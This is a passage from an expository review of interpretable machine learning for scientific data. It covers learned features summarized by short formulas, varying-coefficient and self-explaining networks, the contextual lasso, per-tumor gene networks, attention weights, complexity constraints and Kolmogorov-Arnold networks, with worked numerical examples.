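|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image network | 1,040 | 9,697 | 99.7% |
| Learned features, dense classifier | 1,040 | 8,641 | 99.0% |
| Learned features, sparse classifier | 23 | 180 | 97.0% |
| Learned features, short formula | None | 17 | 97.4% |

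Soelistyo and Lowe summarize this as about 98% of the accuracy of the black-box benchmark, the dense classifier on the same learned features. The figure is nearly the same against the ordinary image network. But the error rate rises from 0.3% for the image network to 2.6% for the formula, or from about 2 to about 21 mistakes on 800 test images, which is a bigger difference than the 98% figure suggests. Whether that matters depends on whether the scientist wants to sort cells or to understand them.

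The formula they discuss in most detail is

f = z₂₉(z₁₇² + z₂₁²) − exp(exp(z₃))

and it classifies a cell as metaphase if f is zero or more. Soelistyo and Lowe interpret z₃ and z₂₉ as size, and z₁₇ and z₂₁ as eccentricity, meaning how elongated the chromatin is. If z₂₉ = 1, z₁₇ = 2 and the others are 0, then f = 4 − 2.7 = 1.3, so the cell is in metaphase. Raising z₃ to 1 changes f to 4 − 15.2 = −11.2, so the cell is in interphase. If z₁₇ and z₂₁ are both 0, which they read as perfect roundness, f is always negative.

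### Who named the features, and who checked?

Soelistyo and Lowe chose the names by varying one of the 32 numbers at a time, having the decoder draw the corresponding images, and judging what changed. They do not report comparing the numbers with direct measurements of the chromatin's area or elongation, which would have been the obvious test of grounding. The images show what the decoder draws for a given number, but they do not rule out that the encoder also responds to something else, such as brightness.

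Soelistyo and Lowe use the label "size" inconsistently. They first describe two of the features as encoding the size of the chromatin signature, but later call them "cell size" and conclude that metaphase cells tend to be smaller than interphase cells. To explain another result, they note that metaphase cells tend to be larger, since they are about to divide. Both statements can be true if the chromatin is compact and the cell around it is large. A reader who had only the formula and its labels would wrongly conclude that the cells themselves tend to be smaller in metaphase.

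Other evidence partly supports the names. The researchers altered images in the direction that most damaged each model's prediction. For the ordinary image network, the damaging changes looked like scattered noise. For the sparse classifiers and the formula, turning an interphase cell into a metaphase one meant carving a pill-shaped region out of the central chromatin. These models therefore respond to the chromatin's shape, although the test cannot separate size from elongation.

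The dense classifier used a shortcut: it was more likely to classify a cell as metaphase when the cell's surroundings were less crowded. The researchers could reverse its classification by changing only the features that described the surroundings. They suggest that large dividing cells push their neighbours away. Some of the accuracy lost in the sparse models may have come from this shortcut.

The formula itself is less certain than it looks. The paper's supplement lists twenty formulas with accuracies between 96.9% and 97.8%, and they classify some round cells differently. One of them, with 97.0% accuracy, is z₁₇² + z₂₁² + z₂₉ − 6 exp(sin z₃). For a perfectly round cell with z₂₉ = 3 and z₃ = −1.5, it gives 0.8, which means metaphase, but the formula above never classifies a round cell as metaphase. The ten sparse classifiers also all used the same trained autoencoder, which weakens the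 evidence from their agreement. An autoencoder trained with a different random seed could have produced different features to choose from.

When Soelistyo and Lowe gave the models a blank image, the sparse classifiers classified it as interphase. The values of the four features explained that result, but Soelistyo and Lowe concede that they could not explain why the encoder had assigned those values. The formula is short, but Rowan and Doostan do not accept that as sufficient for interpretability, and the encoder that supplies its inputs remains opaque.

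### What designed features leave out

The main objection to feature engineering is that a model can reveal only what the designer's features can express. A pathway score cannot show that a single gene accounts for the pathway's whole effect, and a gene missing from the pathway database is not included in any score. If a disease doubled the number of every type of bacterium in the gut, log-contrasts would not change, even if they were computed from absolute cell counts.

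Sidak and colleagues describe a case in which engineered features predicted worse than the original data. Researchers wanted to use gene activity to predict how fast cells grow. They used a model of metabolism to convert the gene readings into estimated rates of chemical reactions, which are closer to the mechanism of growth. Models trained on the reaction rates were consistently less accurate than models trained on the gene readings. Using both gave about the same accuracy as the gene readings alone, and slightly better accuracy in one case.

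The objection is right about the limits, but using unprocessed data does not avoid them. In the simulations of gut bacteria, the cause of the disease was harder to identify from the unprocessed proportions than it would have been from a log-contrast. The choice of features also leaves much of the answer open. A designer who builds pathway scores decides that the model will weigh pathways, but the data still determine which pathways matter and in which direction.

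A scientist can also check for lost information by training a second model on the raw inputs, as the researchers studying cell growth did. If the second model is clearly more accurate, the features probably omit something relevant. Equal accuracy is weaker evidence that nothing relevant is missing, since Karwowska and colleagues found that quite different inputs can predict a disease about equally well.

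A network can learn features that its designer did not list, and Melchior sees an opportunity in those that nobody has named yet. The idea is to tie some of the learned features to known quantities and then examine the rest. Many will be noise or irrelevant, such as the angle at which a galaxy appears in an image, but others may reflect a pattern new to the field. The cell images do not test this idea, because biologists already knew what distinguishes metaphase from interphase and could recognize it in the decoded pictures. An unfamiliar property would be much harder to name by eye, and there might be no existing measurement to check the name against.

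## Localization and coefficients that differ between samples

An input can be meaningful but matter in only some samples. For example, the temperature of a kitchen may help predict a house's electricity use at dinnertime but not at three in the morning. Localization lets a model give an input different coefficients in different samples, instead of one fixed coefficient.

Quinn and colleagues describe two forms of localization. In personalization, part of the network computes a new set of coefficients for each sample, so each patient can have their own linear model. With sample-specific routines, the network has a few sets of parameters and uses a different set for each type of input. Quinn and colleagues suggest routines for predicting RNA splicing, in which a cell cuts a segment out of an RNA molecule and joins the ends. The network could use one set of parameters where it detects the start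 of a segment and another where it detects the end.

Two routines with ten weights each give a scientist twenty weights to interpret. Personalization can produce ten new weights for every sample, so it is more flexible, but its weights are much harder to determine.

### From varying coefficients to self-explaining networks

Statisticians personalized models long before anyone used neural networks to do it. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, describe the varying-coefficient model, which Hastie and Tibshirani proposed in 1993. Each coefficient is a smooth function of another variable:

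y = β₀ + x₁β₁(r₁) + … + x_pβ_p(r_p)

The variables r are called effect modifiers. If x₁ is the dose of a drug and r₁ is the patient's age, β₁ might be 2 at age 30 and 0.5 at age 80. Contextual explanation networks, from Al-Shedivat and colleagues, replaced the smooth functions with a neural network, which can compute coefficients from complex data such as text or images.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, went further and let the inputs modify their own effects. Their self-explaining neural network has the form

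f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θ_k(x)h_k(x)

A self-explaining neural network has three parts. An encoder, h, turns the inputs into a few concepts. A second network, θ, computes a coefficient for each concept. An aggregator then combines the products of the concepts and their coefficients, usually by adding them. If a sample has concept values (3, 4) and coefficients (2, −1), the output is 6 − 4 = 2, and those four numbers are the explanation. DeepCoDA uses a similar design to give each patient their own weights on log-contrasts of gut bacteria.

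The concepts can be the raw inputs, expert-defined features, or features the network learns. For learned concepts, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola train the encoder as an autoencoder and illustrate each concept with the training examples that score highest on it.

They set five conditions for such a model:

1. The aggregator combines the products additively.
2. Raising any product never lowers the output.
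3. Near any given sample, a small change in the concepts produces only a small change in the coefficients.
4. Each concept is interpretable.
5. There are few concepts.

A plain sum meets conditions 1 and 2, training has to enforce condition 3, and the designer has to ensure 4 and 5 for each application. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola warn that, without further constraints, a model with varying coefficients is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep network. For example, given any opaque network F, we can set θ₁(x) = F(x)/x₁ and every other coefficient to zero. Then θ₁(x)x₁ equals F(x) whenever x₁ isn't zero. The model has the required form, but its only nonzero coefficient is as opaque as F.

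They therefore add a penalty during training. When the concepts are the raw inputs, training minimizes

prediction error + λ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to a small change in each input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a separate encoder, the penalty becomes ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖, where J(x) gives each concept's sensitivity to each input. If the penalty is close to zero, a coefficient of 3 means roughly what it would in an ordinary linear model, where a small increase in the input raises the output by about three times as much.

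In tests, the penalty reduced accuracy only slightly. On images of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% at its strongest setting. On two other datasets, a stronger penalty made the coefficients more stable but tended to reduce accuracy, although the penalty often improved accuracy. The explanations changed much less between similar inputs than those from post hoc methods.

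### Two readings of y = x + xz

Even a perfect fit can leave the coefficients ambiguous. Suppose a self-explaining network takes x and z as its inputs, with no encoder, and has to learn Quinn and colleagues' equation y = x + xz. It could do so with either of these pairs of coefficients:

(1 + z)·x + 0·z = x + xz

1·x + x·z = x + xz

The coefficients (1 + z, 0) imply that z never matters, while (1, x) imply that z matters whenever x isn't zero. When x = 10 and z = 2, both pairs of coefficients give an output of 30. But (1 + z, 0) attribute all 30 to x, while (1, x) attribute 10 to x and 20 to z.

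This is a worse failure of identifiability than the one with two genes that always switch on together, which an experiment could resolve. Here the two pairs give the same output for every possible x and z, so no experiment could distinguish them. The pair (1 + z, 0) also comes from the construction above, since 1 + z is the whole function divided by x.

The stability penalty does not settle the matter either. The gradient of x + xz is (1 + z, x). If the coefficients equaled the gradient, and the model had no offset, its output would be

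(1 + z)·x + x·z = x + 2xz

That gives 50 instead of 30 when x = 10 and z = 2, so the network can't fit the equation exactly and also bring the penalty to zero. Without an offset, it could do both only if doubling every input doubled the output, and here doubling x and z gives 2x + 4xz. An offset of −xz would correct the error, but part of the interaction between x and z would then be in a term that has no coefficient to read.

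For this sample, the penalty is 10 for the pair (1 + z, 0) and 2 for the pair (1, x), so training would tend towards the second pair. When x = 1 and z = 5, the penalties are 1 and 5, so training would tend towards the first. Changing the units of x can also reverse which penalty is larger, so the interpretation may depend on an arbitrary choice of units.

### Separating context from explanatory variables

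A designer can avoid this ambiguity by making each input either an explanatory variable, which has a coefficient, or a context variable, which determines the coefficients. In the example y = x + x·z, if z is the context, the model is y = β(z)x, and the only solution is β(z) = 1 + z. If x is the context and the offset may also vary, the offset is x and the coefficient on z is also x. Each version has a single interpretation. The first describes how the effect of x depends on z, and the second describes how the effect of z depends on x.

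Thompson, Dezfouli and Kohn (2023), in *The Contextual Lasso*, combine this separation with sparsity, so that the context also determines which explanatory variables the model uses at all:

prediction = x₁β₁(z) + … + x_pβ_p(z), with many of the β_j(z) equal to zero

A neural network computes a provisional coefficient for each explanatory variable from the context z. A final layer then moves each coefficient towards zero by a threshold t, and any coefficient with an absolute value below t becomes exactly zero. During training, the layer sets t so that the coefficients' absolute values, averaged over the samples, stay within a limit.

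For example, suppose two samples have provisional coefficients (3, 1) and (0.5, −2), and the budget is an average of 1.5 per sample. A threshold of 1 leaves (2, 0) and (0, −1). The absolute values add up to 3 across the two samples, which meets the budget. The model uses only the first variable for the first sample and only the second variable for the second. After training, the threshold stays fixed, so a new sample may exceed the budget.

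Thompson and colleagues tested the method on 19,375 energy readings from a house in Belgium. The explanatory variables were 25 measurements of temperature, humidity and weather, and the context was the time of day, the day of the week and the month. In the results below, an error of 1 would be no better than a model that ignores all the inputs:

| Model | Relative error | Average number of variables used |
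|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.690 | 11.6 |
| Ordinary deep network | 0.433 | 25 |
| Varying coefficients without sparsity | 0.387 | 25 |
| Contextual lasso | 0.356 | 2.8 |

Between 10 pm and 6 am, the median share of nonzero coefficients was zero. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the sensors had little activity to detect in the house at night.

The contextual lasso's reported advantage is even larger on voice recordings from 42 people with Parkinson's disease, with age and sex as the context. Its relative error in predicting how far the disease had progressed was 0.113, compared with 0.263 for the next best method. In the fitted model, one measure of noise in speech was irrelevant at age 70 but not at 75 or 80. These results need some caution because the random split divided the 5,875 observations rather than the patients, so the same person could appear in both the training and the test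 data. Among 42 people, age and sex come close to identifying an individual, so the network may partly have learned the voices of particular patients instead of a general effect of age.

Varying coefficients don't always help: the ordinary lasso predicted better on simulated data whose true coefficients were the same for every sample. Thompson and colleagues also retrained their network with different random seeds. With 10,000 samples, it selected almost the same variables each time, but the selections differed more when there were few samples or many variables.

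The scientist still has to decide which variables are context, and Thompson and colleagues know of no definitive rule for doing so. They recommend treating a variable as explanatory if its exact effect is of interest, and as context if it probably changes the effects of other variables. A variable treated as context, however, has no coefficient of its own to interpret.

### A gene network for each tumor

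Separating out the context lets researchers estimate quantities that they could not estimate from a single sample alone. For example, cancer researchers would like to know how genes influence one another in a particular tumor, but they often have only one measurement of its gene activity, which is not enough to calculate a correlation. They usually pool all tumors of the same type instead, which hides the differences between them.

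Ellington, Lengerich and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to estimate sample-specific transcriptional networks for 7,000 tumors*, instead estimated a separate gene network for each of 7,997 tissue samples. A gene network in this sense is a table of how strongly the activity of each gene is related to that of every other. They assumed that every tumor's network is a mixture of a few shared networks, or archetypes:

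network = f₁(C)A₁ + … + f_K(C)A_K

The archetypes A₁ to A_K are the same for all tumors. A neural network f computes the mixing weights from the context C, which includes clinical records, mutations and the mix of cells in the biopsy. If the relationship between two genes is 0.8 in one archetype and 0.2 in another, and a tumor's weights on them are 0.75 and 0.25, the relationship in that tumor is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. The model learns the archetypes and the mixing weights together.

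Nobody knows the true network of a tumor, so Ellington and colleagues measured how well each estimated network predicted gene activity in held-out samples. They tried correlation, Markov and neighborhood networks. Correlation networks represent how the activity of two genes rises and falls together, while the other two represent what remains of that relationship after accounting for the other genes in the network.

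| Kind of network | Error with one network per cancer type | Error with one network per tumor | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov | 0.368 | 0.322 | 14.6% |
| Neighborhood | 0.351 | 0.296 | 18.1% |
| Correlation | 0.673 | 0.529 | 20.2% |

The average errors imply slightly different reductions, of about 12.5%, 15.7% and 21.4%, but the advantage is clear either way. Sharing data helps most with rare cancers. One kidney cancer had only 75 training samples, but a network for that cancer alone would have 2,500 entries to estimate. Ellington and colleagues also left out each of the 25 cancer types in turn, trained the model on the other 24, and tested it on the missing type. The model reduced the error for 22 of the 25 types.

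Their simulations used pairs of variables whose correlation equaled the context, a number between −1 and 1. When the data covered many different contexts, the method recovered the correlations even with one sample per context. With too few contexts, the neural network couldn't learn how the correlation depends on the context, and the method could do worse than fitting each context separately or fitting a single model to all the data.

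A biologist also can't use the tumor networks to identify relationships between individual genes. Because of hardware limits, Ellington and colleagues compressed the genes into 50 "metagenes", each a weighted mixture of many known cancer genes, so an entry in the table relates one mixture to another.

A tumor's network depends only on its context, so two patients with identical context get identical networks even if their genes behave differently. When Ellington and colleagues grouped thyroid cancers by their networks, one group had very poor survival and two had no recorded deaths. But one of the groups without deaths consisted almost entirely of patients whose race was missing from the records. Ellington and colleagues relate this split to known racial disparities in thyroid cancer, but a missing entry may equally reflect how a hospital kept its records. It could affect the networks only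 because race was part of the context.

### Stable coefficients on unstable concepts

A stable coefficient is of limited use if a small change in the input can sharply change the concept it multiplies. The penalty on self-explaining networks limits how fast the coefficients change relative to the concepts, but nothing limits how fast the concepts change relative to the inputs.

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, exploited this gap in a self-explaining network they had trained to recognize handwritten digits using 12 concepts. They searched for small changes to an image that would alter its concept values but not its classification. In one case, they gave a 9 nearly the same concept values as a 2, and the network still classified it as a 9. Across the test images, the concept values of an altered image and an image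 of a different digit typically differed less than those of two unaltered images of the same digit. The coefficients hardly changed, which surprised the researchers.

Zheng and colleagues also tested a network that classifies an image by its distances to learned examples of each digit. The network's coefficients are the same for every image, so it satisfies the stability condition perfectly. Yet they could alter an image of a 2 so that the nearest example was a 0 and the network still classified it as a 2.

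Scientific data rarely come from someone trying to deceive the model, and ordinary measurement noise would seldom resemble these deliberate changes. The experiment still shows that the usual stability score covers only half of the explanation. Scientists who use learned concepts should also check whether the concept values stay stable when they repeat the measurements or add realistic noise to them.

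### Attention weights as explanations

Attention is the most common way to give each sample its own weights, and it raises a similar problem. In the text classifiers that researchers have debated most, a network processes a document in both directions and computes a hidden state for each word. Attention gives each hidden state a weight, and the classifier uses the weighted sum. Each hidden state also contains information about the surrounding words, so its weight may not measure the importance of the word itself.

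Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this interpretation by comparing attention weights with other measures of importance, such as how much the output changes when a word is deleted. They also looked for different attention weights that would leave the output almost unchanged, first by shuffling the weights and then by searching for the most different set they could find. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), attention did not correlate consistently with the other measures, and many alternative weights gave similar outputs. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) applied the same tests to medical records and found that alternative weights left the predictions unchanged in a large majority of cases.

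As with duplicated inputs, different weights can give the same sum when two words have the same hidden state. If both states equal 2, the weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both give a weighted sum of 2, but a reader would pick a different word as the important one in each case.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), questioning the assumptions that a valid explanation must agree with other measures of importance and must be the only one possible. They proposed tests for when attention can serve as an explanation, including one that uses a simple diagnostic network. In another, they successfully trained models to have different attention weights. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) takes this result as a sign that attention is not always faithful.

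The existence of alternative weights shows that the weights are not identifiable. Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that it doesn't show that a particular model ignores its own weights, which is a separate failure. Changing the weights and watching the output is a better test of faithfulness. *The elephant in the interpretability room* reports that Serrano and Smith did this in 2019 and found that the weights often failed to identify the hidden states that mattered most to the prediction. It also describes a training method that lowers the attention on chosen words even though the model demonstrably still relies on them. Scientists should therefore use attention weights as a measure of importance only if removing the highly weighted inputs changes the predictions.

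Another option is to train the attention weights to reflect each input's importance. Marcinkevičs and Vogt describe a design by Schwab and colleagues that calculates how much the prediction error would rise without each input, then uses a penalty to push the attention weights towards each input's share of the total increase. If the increases for three inputs are 6, 3 and 1, the target weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Marcinkevičs and Vogt still consider the connection between prediction and explanation less transparent than in a self-explaining network.

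### Varying coefficients on chosen features

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, conclude that the network should not learn the features at all. An ordinary network already adds up learned features in its last layer, so it has one black box. A self-explaining network with learned concepts has two, one that produces the concepts and another that produces the coefficients. Lobet and Chiaromonte keep only the second. Their models, which they call pseudo-linear, have the form

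ŷ = a + π₁(x)z₁ + … + π_n(x)z_n

The scientist chooses features z that they already understand, and the network computes the coefficients π from the data x. x and z can be the same, or x could be a satellite image and z a short table of measurements.

Lobet and Chiaromonte call an explanation aligned if it directly produces the prediction through a simple operation on interpretable features. This guarantees that the explanation is faithful, but not that it is identifiable. For example, with features x and z, the coefficients (1 + z, 0) and (1, x) are both aligned explanations of y = x + xz.

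An aligned explanation may also be meaningless. Lobet and Chiaromonte trained several versions of their network to detect triangles in artificial images, where they knew which pixels belonged to a triangle. One version computed its coefficients with a simple final stage that ignored how the pixels were arranged. It classified the images accurately, but its coefficients picked out the triangles hardly better than chance. The network had evidently computed the answer early and then spread it arbitrarily over the pixels. Versions whose final stage built up the coefficients as an image picked out the triangles much better. Showing the network the correct pixels for 25 training images, or 3% of the total, improved the coefficients further without reducing accuracy.

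Averaging several networks is another way to steady the coefficients. An average of opaque models is normally harder to interpret than any one of them, but averaging pseudo-linear models with the same features gives another pseudo-linear model, whose coefficients are the averages of the originals. If two models give a feature the coefficients 2 and 4, their average prediction is the same as that of one model with a coefficient of 3.

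Lobet and Chiaromonte also tried the method on satellite images of floods. They trained one network on maps that showed which pixels were under water, and a pseudo-linear network only on the total flooded and unflooded area in each image. The pseudo-linear network's coefficients still formed a recognizable map. The network found 80% of the flooded pixels, compared with 90% for the network trained on maps, and its average error in estimating area was 57% lower. Its coefficients were sharper than those in the triangle experiment. Lobet and Chiaromonte attribute this to the target, because predicting an exact area requires more spatial detail than deciding whether a triangle is present. But the two experiments also used different images, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the target.

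## Constraints that limit a model's complexity

Letting coefficients vary makes a model more flexible, so the self-explaining network needed a stability penalty and the contextual lasso needed a budget. Models with fixed coefficients need such constraints too. Quinn and colleagues distinguish knowledge constraints, which come from existing knowledge in a field, from complexity constraints, which limit a model's form regardless of the subject. A researcher may want a complexity constraint for a practical reason, such as to keep a network from fitting noise, or because the process under study seems to have that form, as when the effects of several causes add up.

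If E(w) is the prediction error at weights w, the researcher can impose a constraint in two ways:

hard: minimize E(w), using only weights that obey the rule

soft: minimize E(w) + λP(w)

Here P(w) measures how badly the weights break the rule, and λ sets how heavily violations are penalized. Suppose a weight must not be negative, but the error is (w + 2)², which is smallest at w = −2. A hard constraint gives w = 0. A soft constraint that adds a penalty of λw² for a negative weight gives w = −2/(1 + λ), which is −1 if λ is 1 and −0.2 if λ is 9. Readers of a softly constrained model therefore have to check whether the fitted weights satisfy the rule. Under a hard constraint the weights always satisfy it, so readers have to use the error to judge whether the rule fits the data. In this example, the error rises from 0 without the constraint to 4 with it.

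### Four constraints on one unit

Quinn and colleagues describe four complexity constraints: linearity, sparsity, non-negativity and discretization. They illustrate them with a unit whose inputs have the weights −5.1, 3, 4.2 and 0.7:

| Constraint | Condition | Weights | Sum if every input is 1 | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Sum = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ | −5.1, 3, 4.2, 0.7 | 2.8 | Raising x₃ by 1 always adds 4.2 |
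| Sparsity | At most two nonzero weights | −5.1, 0, 4.2, 0 | −0.9 | The unit ignores x₂ and x₄ |
| Non-negativity | Every weight at least 0 | 0, 3, 4.2, 0.7 | 7.9 | Raising an input never lowers the sum |
| Discretization | Every weight 0 or 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | The sum is x₂ + x₃ |

The sums differ so much that a researcher cannot impose these constraints just by editing a finished network. For example, a ReLU would turn −0.9 into 0, but training had adjusted the later layers to an output of 2.8. The researcher has to apply the constraint during training or refit the remaining weights afterwards. If x₂ and x₄ were 1 in nearly every sample, refitting could replace them with a bias of 3.7 and restore the sum to 2.8. If they varied more, refitting could recover only the part of their contribution that the other inputs predict.

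In a linear model, one number describes an input's effect in every sample. Quinn and colleagues also count ReLU units as linear-like because each is linear whenever its sum is positive. Stacking these units loses much of the benefit because an input's effect then depends on which units are active, as in the exclusive-or network.

In a sparse model, a zero weight means that the unit doesn't use that input. The input may still be related to the outcome, because the unit may use a duplicate of it instead.

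Non-negativity stops contributions from cancelling. If the inputs are non-negative too, each contribution is a share of the total, so x₃ supplies 4.2 of the 7.9, or 53%. Quinn and colleagues suggest that this matches how people reason, by adding up relevant signals. However, the unit cannot represent a factor that lowers the outcome unless the designer adds a reversed version of that input. The constraint also removes suppressors, such as x₂ in the earlier example, where x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal s from x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d. Dropping x₂ removes the misleading weight but makes the model much less accurate. If s and d are unrelated and vary equally, the best remaining model is x₁/2, whose squared error is half the variance of s.

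Discretization turns a weighted sum into a count or a logical rule. If x₂ and x₃ can only be 0 or 1, then requiring their sum to reach 2 means "both", and requiring it to reach 1 means "at least one". Decision trees are built from such yes-or-no rules. Ordinary training changes weights in small steps, so it can't move a weight directly from 0 to 1. Quinn and colleagues mention a secondary algorithm that rounds the weights to whole numbers. Rounding discards some differences between weights and changes the trained network, so the researcher should measure the accuracy again afterwards.

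### Why an L1 penalty produces zeros

The usual soft constraints on weights are the lasso's penalty on absolute values, called L1, and the penalty on squares that the elastic net adds to it, called L2. Quinn and colleagues mention them together as ways to get sparsity, but only the L1 penalty sets weights to exactly zero. To see why, take a single weight whose best value without a penalty is a:

L1: minimize ½(w − a)² + λ|w|, which gives w = a − λ if a > λ, w = a + λ if a < −λ, and w = 0 otherwise

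L2: minimize ½(w − a)² + ½λw², which gives w = a/(1 + λ)

Starting from w = 0, a small step towards a reduces the error by |a| per unit. The L1 penalty adds λ per unit, so the step lowers the sum of error and penalty only if |a| is larger than λ. The L2 penalty adds almost nothing for a small step away from zero, so some step always lowers the sum.

If the inputs are uncorrelated and share a common scale, the formulas apply to each weight separately. With λ = 1, the L1 penalty changes the weights (−5.1, 3, 4.2, 0.7) to (−4.1, 2, 3.2, 0), and the L2 penalty changes them to (−2.55, 1.5, 2.1, 0.35). The L1 penalty also shrinks the weights that remain nonzero, so they understate the effects of their inputs. Researchers can correct this by refitting the model without the penalty, using only the selected inputs. They should also rescale the inputs before applying either penalty. A weight of 3 per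 meter is 0.03 per centimeter, so a change of units would greatly reduce the penalty on the same effect.

The penalties also treat duplicated inputs differently. In the earlier example, where the outcome is three times the inputs' common value, suppose that the inputs have a mean square of 1 and λ is again 1. The L2 penalty then gives a unique solution, with weights (1, 1). The L1 penalty reduces the total weight from 3 to 2 but does not determine how that total is divided between the two inputs. A widely used algorithm for the lasso starts with all weights at zero and updates them one at a time. Here it would set the first weight to 2 and leave the second at zero, because changing the second would not improve the fit enough to offset the penalty. If a biologist swapped the two columns of the table, the algorithm would select the other gene.

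### Additive models

A linear model forces every input's effect to be a straight line. A generalized additive model replaces each line with a curve but still adds up the results:

g(expected y) = μ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p)

Here μ is a constant, and g is a fixed function that suits the outcome, such as the log-odds when the outcome is a probability. On the scale of g, moving x₁ from 2 to 3 changes the prediction by f₁(3) − f₁(2), whatever the other inputs are.

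Some additive models also have terms for pairs of inputs, f_jk(x_j, x_k), which a reader can plot as heat maps. The earlier pneumonia model's 46 inputs form 1,035 pairs, more than anyone would want to inspect, so a readable model has to select a few. Neural additive models compute each single-input term with a separate network. A plot of such a network's output against its input shows everything the network computes, so nobody needs to read its weights.

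The plots are not unique, however. Adding 5 to f₁ and subtracting 5 from f₂ changes no prediction. Requiring each curve to average zero removes that ambiguity, but pairwise terms create a more serious one. If m₁ and m₂ are the means of x₁ and x₂, then

x₁x₂ = m₂x₁ + m₁x₂ − m₁m₂ + (x₁ − m₁)(x₂ − m₂)

A model can express x₁x₂ as a single pairwise term, or as two main effects (terms that each depend on one input alone), a constant and a smaller interaction. If the inputs have means m₁ and m₂, then x₁x₂ = m₂x₁ + m₁x₂ − m₁m₂ + (x₁ − m₁)(x₂ − m₂). When x₁ = 3, x₂ = 4 and the means are 1 and 2, the right side is 6 + 4 − 2 + 4 = 12. If both means were 0, the main effects and the constant would vanish, and the interaction would be 12.

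The slope of x₁'s main effect is the mean of x₂, so it depends on the population. Suppose x₂ is a temperature that averages −5 °C at a mountain station and 5 °C in the valley. The slope would be −5 on the mountain and 5 in the valley, although the same equation holds in both places. Similarly, the effect of x₁ in the exclusive-or network averages to zero only if x₂ is 1 in half the samples. If x₂ were 1 in a tenth of them, the average effect would be 0.8.

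In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019), Lengerich, Tan and colleagues define a pure interaction as variation in the outcome that no smaller set of inputs can represent. They moved all other variation out of the interaction terms of additive models trained on several datasets. The predictions stayed the same, but the plotted effects changed greatly, and some contradicted the originals. They conclude that researchers must specify a data distribution before interpreting such a model.

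One procedure, from *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models* (2022), fits an additive model to the values of a pairwise term, subtracts the fitted curves from that term, and adds them to the main effects. According to *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024), the result is unique if each term averages zero and the product of any two terms does too. The averages can treat all regions of the inputs equally or weight them by how many samples they contain, and this choice can change the sign of an effect, as the temperature example shows.

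*Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (2025) reports that earlier neural additive networks estimate their individual terms poorly, mainly because the terms are not identifiable. The network it proposes has the identifiability conditions built in, so the terms need no correction after training.

### Learned combinations of inputs

Sometimes an outcome depends on a weighted combination of many inputs, which curves for single inputs and pairs describe badly. Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2019), in *Enhancing Explainability of Neural Networks through Architecture Constraints*, use a network that learns such combinations:

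g(expected y) = μ + β₁h₁(w₁ᵀx) + … + β_kh_k(w_kᵀx)

Each list of weights w_j combines the inputs into one number, a small network h_j turns that number into a curve, and β_j scales the curve. Without further limits, the combinations can overlap or even coincide, so their effects are hard to tell apart. Yang and colleagues add five constraints:

1. The absolute values in each w_j have a limited sum, so each combination uses few inputs.
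2. The absolute values of the β_j have a limited sum, so the model uses few combinations.
3. Each curve has a limited average squared second derivative, which keeps it smooth.
4. The lists w_j have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.
5. Each curve has an average of zero and an average square of one.

Condition 5 makes condition 2 effective. Without it, training could reduce the penalty without changing the predictions by doubling a curve and halving its β_j. Because the curves are on a common scale, Yang and colleagues can measure the importance of a combination as |β_j| divided by the sum of all the |β|s. If the limit in condition 1 is exactly 1, the model reduces to a generalized additive model, because the only lists of length 1 that meet the limit are those with a single nonzero entry, such as (1, 0). The list (0.6, 0.8), for example, has length 1 but an absolute sum of 1.4.

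Yang and colleagues prove that this representation is unique if at most one curve is a straight line and no two quadratic curves have the same coefficient on their squared term. Two equations show what can otherwise go wrong:

x₁ = ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂)

x₁² + x₂² = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)²

In the first equation, x₂ appears in both combinations on the right side but not on the left. From the second, a reader could conclude that the outcome depends either on the two inputs separately or on their sum and difference. The function x₁² + 2x₂² has no such alternative, because its coefficients differ.

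In six simulated scenarios, the constrained network predicted as well as standard methods or better. But whether its interpretation is unique depends on the function it has to learn, so a designer can't guarantee uniqueness in advance. The theorem shows when a given function has only one representation, so it doesn't cover duplicated inputs, which leave the function itself undetermined.

### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

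The Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem states that any continuous function of several inputs can be built from addition and functions of one input:

f(x₁, …, x_n) = Σ Φ_q(φ_q,1(x₁) + … + φ_q,n(x_n)), summed over q = 1 to 2n + 1

*KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the Kolmogorov-Arnold network, or KAN, which is inspired by this theorem. Each connection applies its own learned curve, and each unit only sums its inputs. With one layer and one output, a KAN is an ordinary additive model. Further layers apply new curves to the sums, which lets the network represent interactions. A scientist can plot each curve and try to replace it with a known function, such as a sine or a logarithm. Researchers have used KANs to look for physical laws and solve differential equations, and *Scientific Machine Learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reviews these and other applications.

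*KAN 2.0* (2024), which the journal Physical Review X published in 2025, shows that readable curves do not always make a readable network. When the researchers trained a KAN to multiply x and y, it used the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

The network computes the product xy as ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6. Every curve in the network is a straight line or a parabola, but the researchers still needed some thought to recognize the product. They therefore added units that multiply, and the new network learned the product directly.

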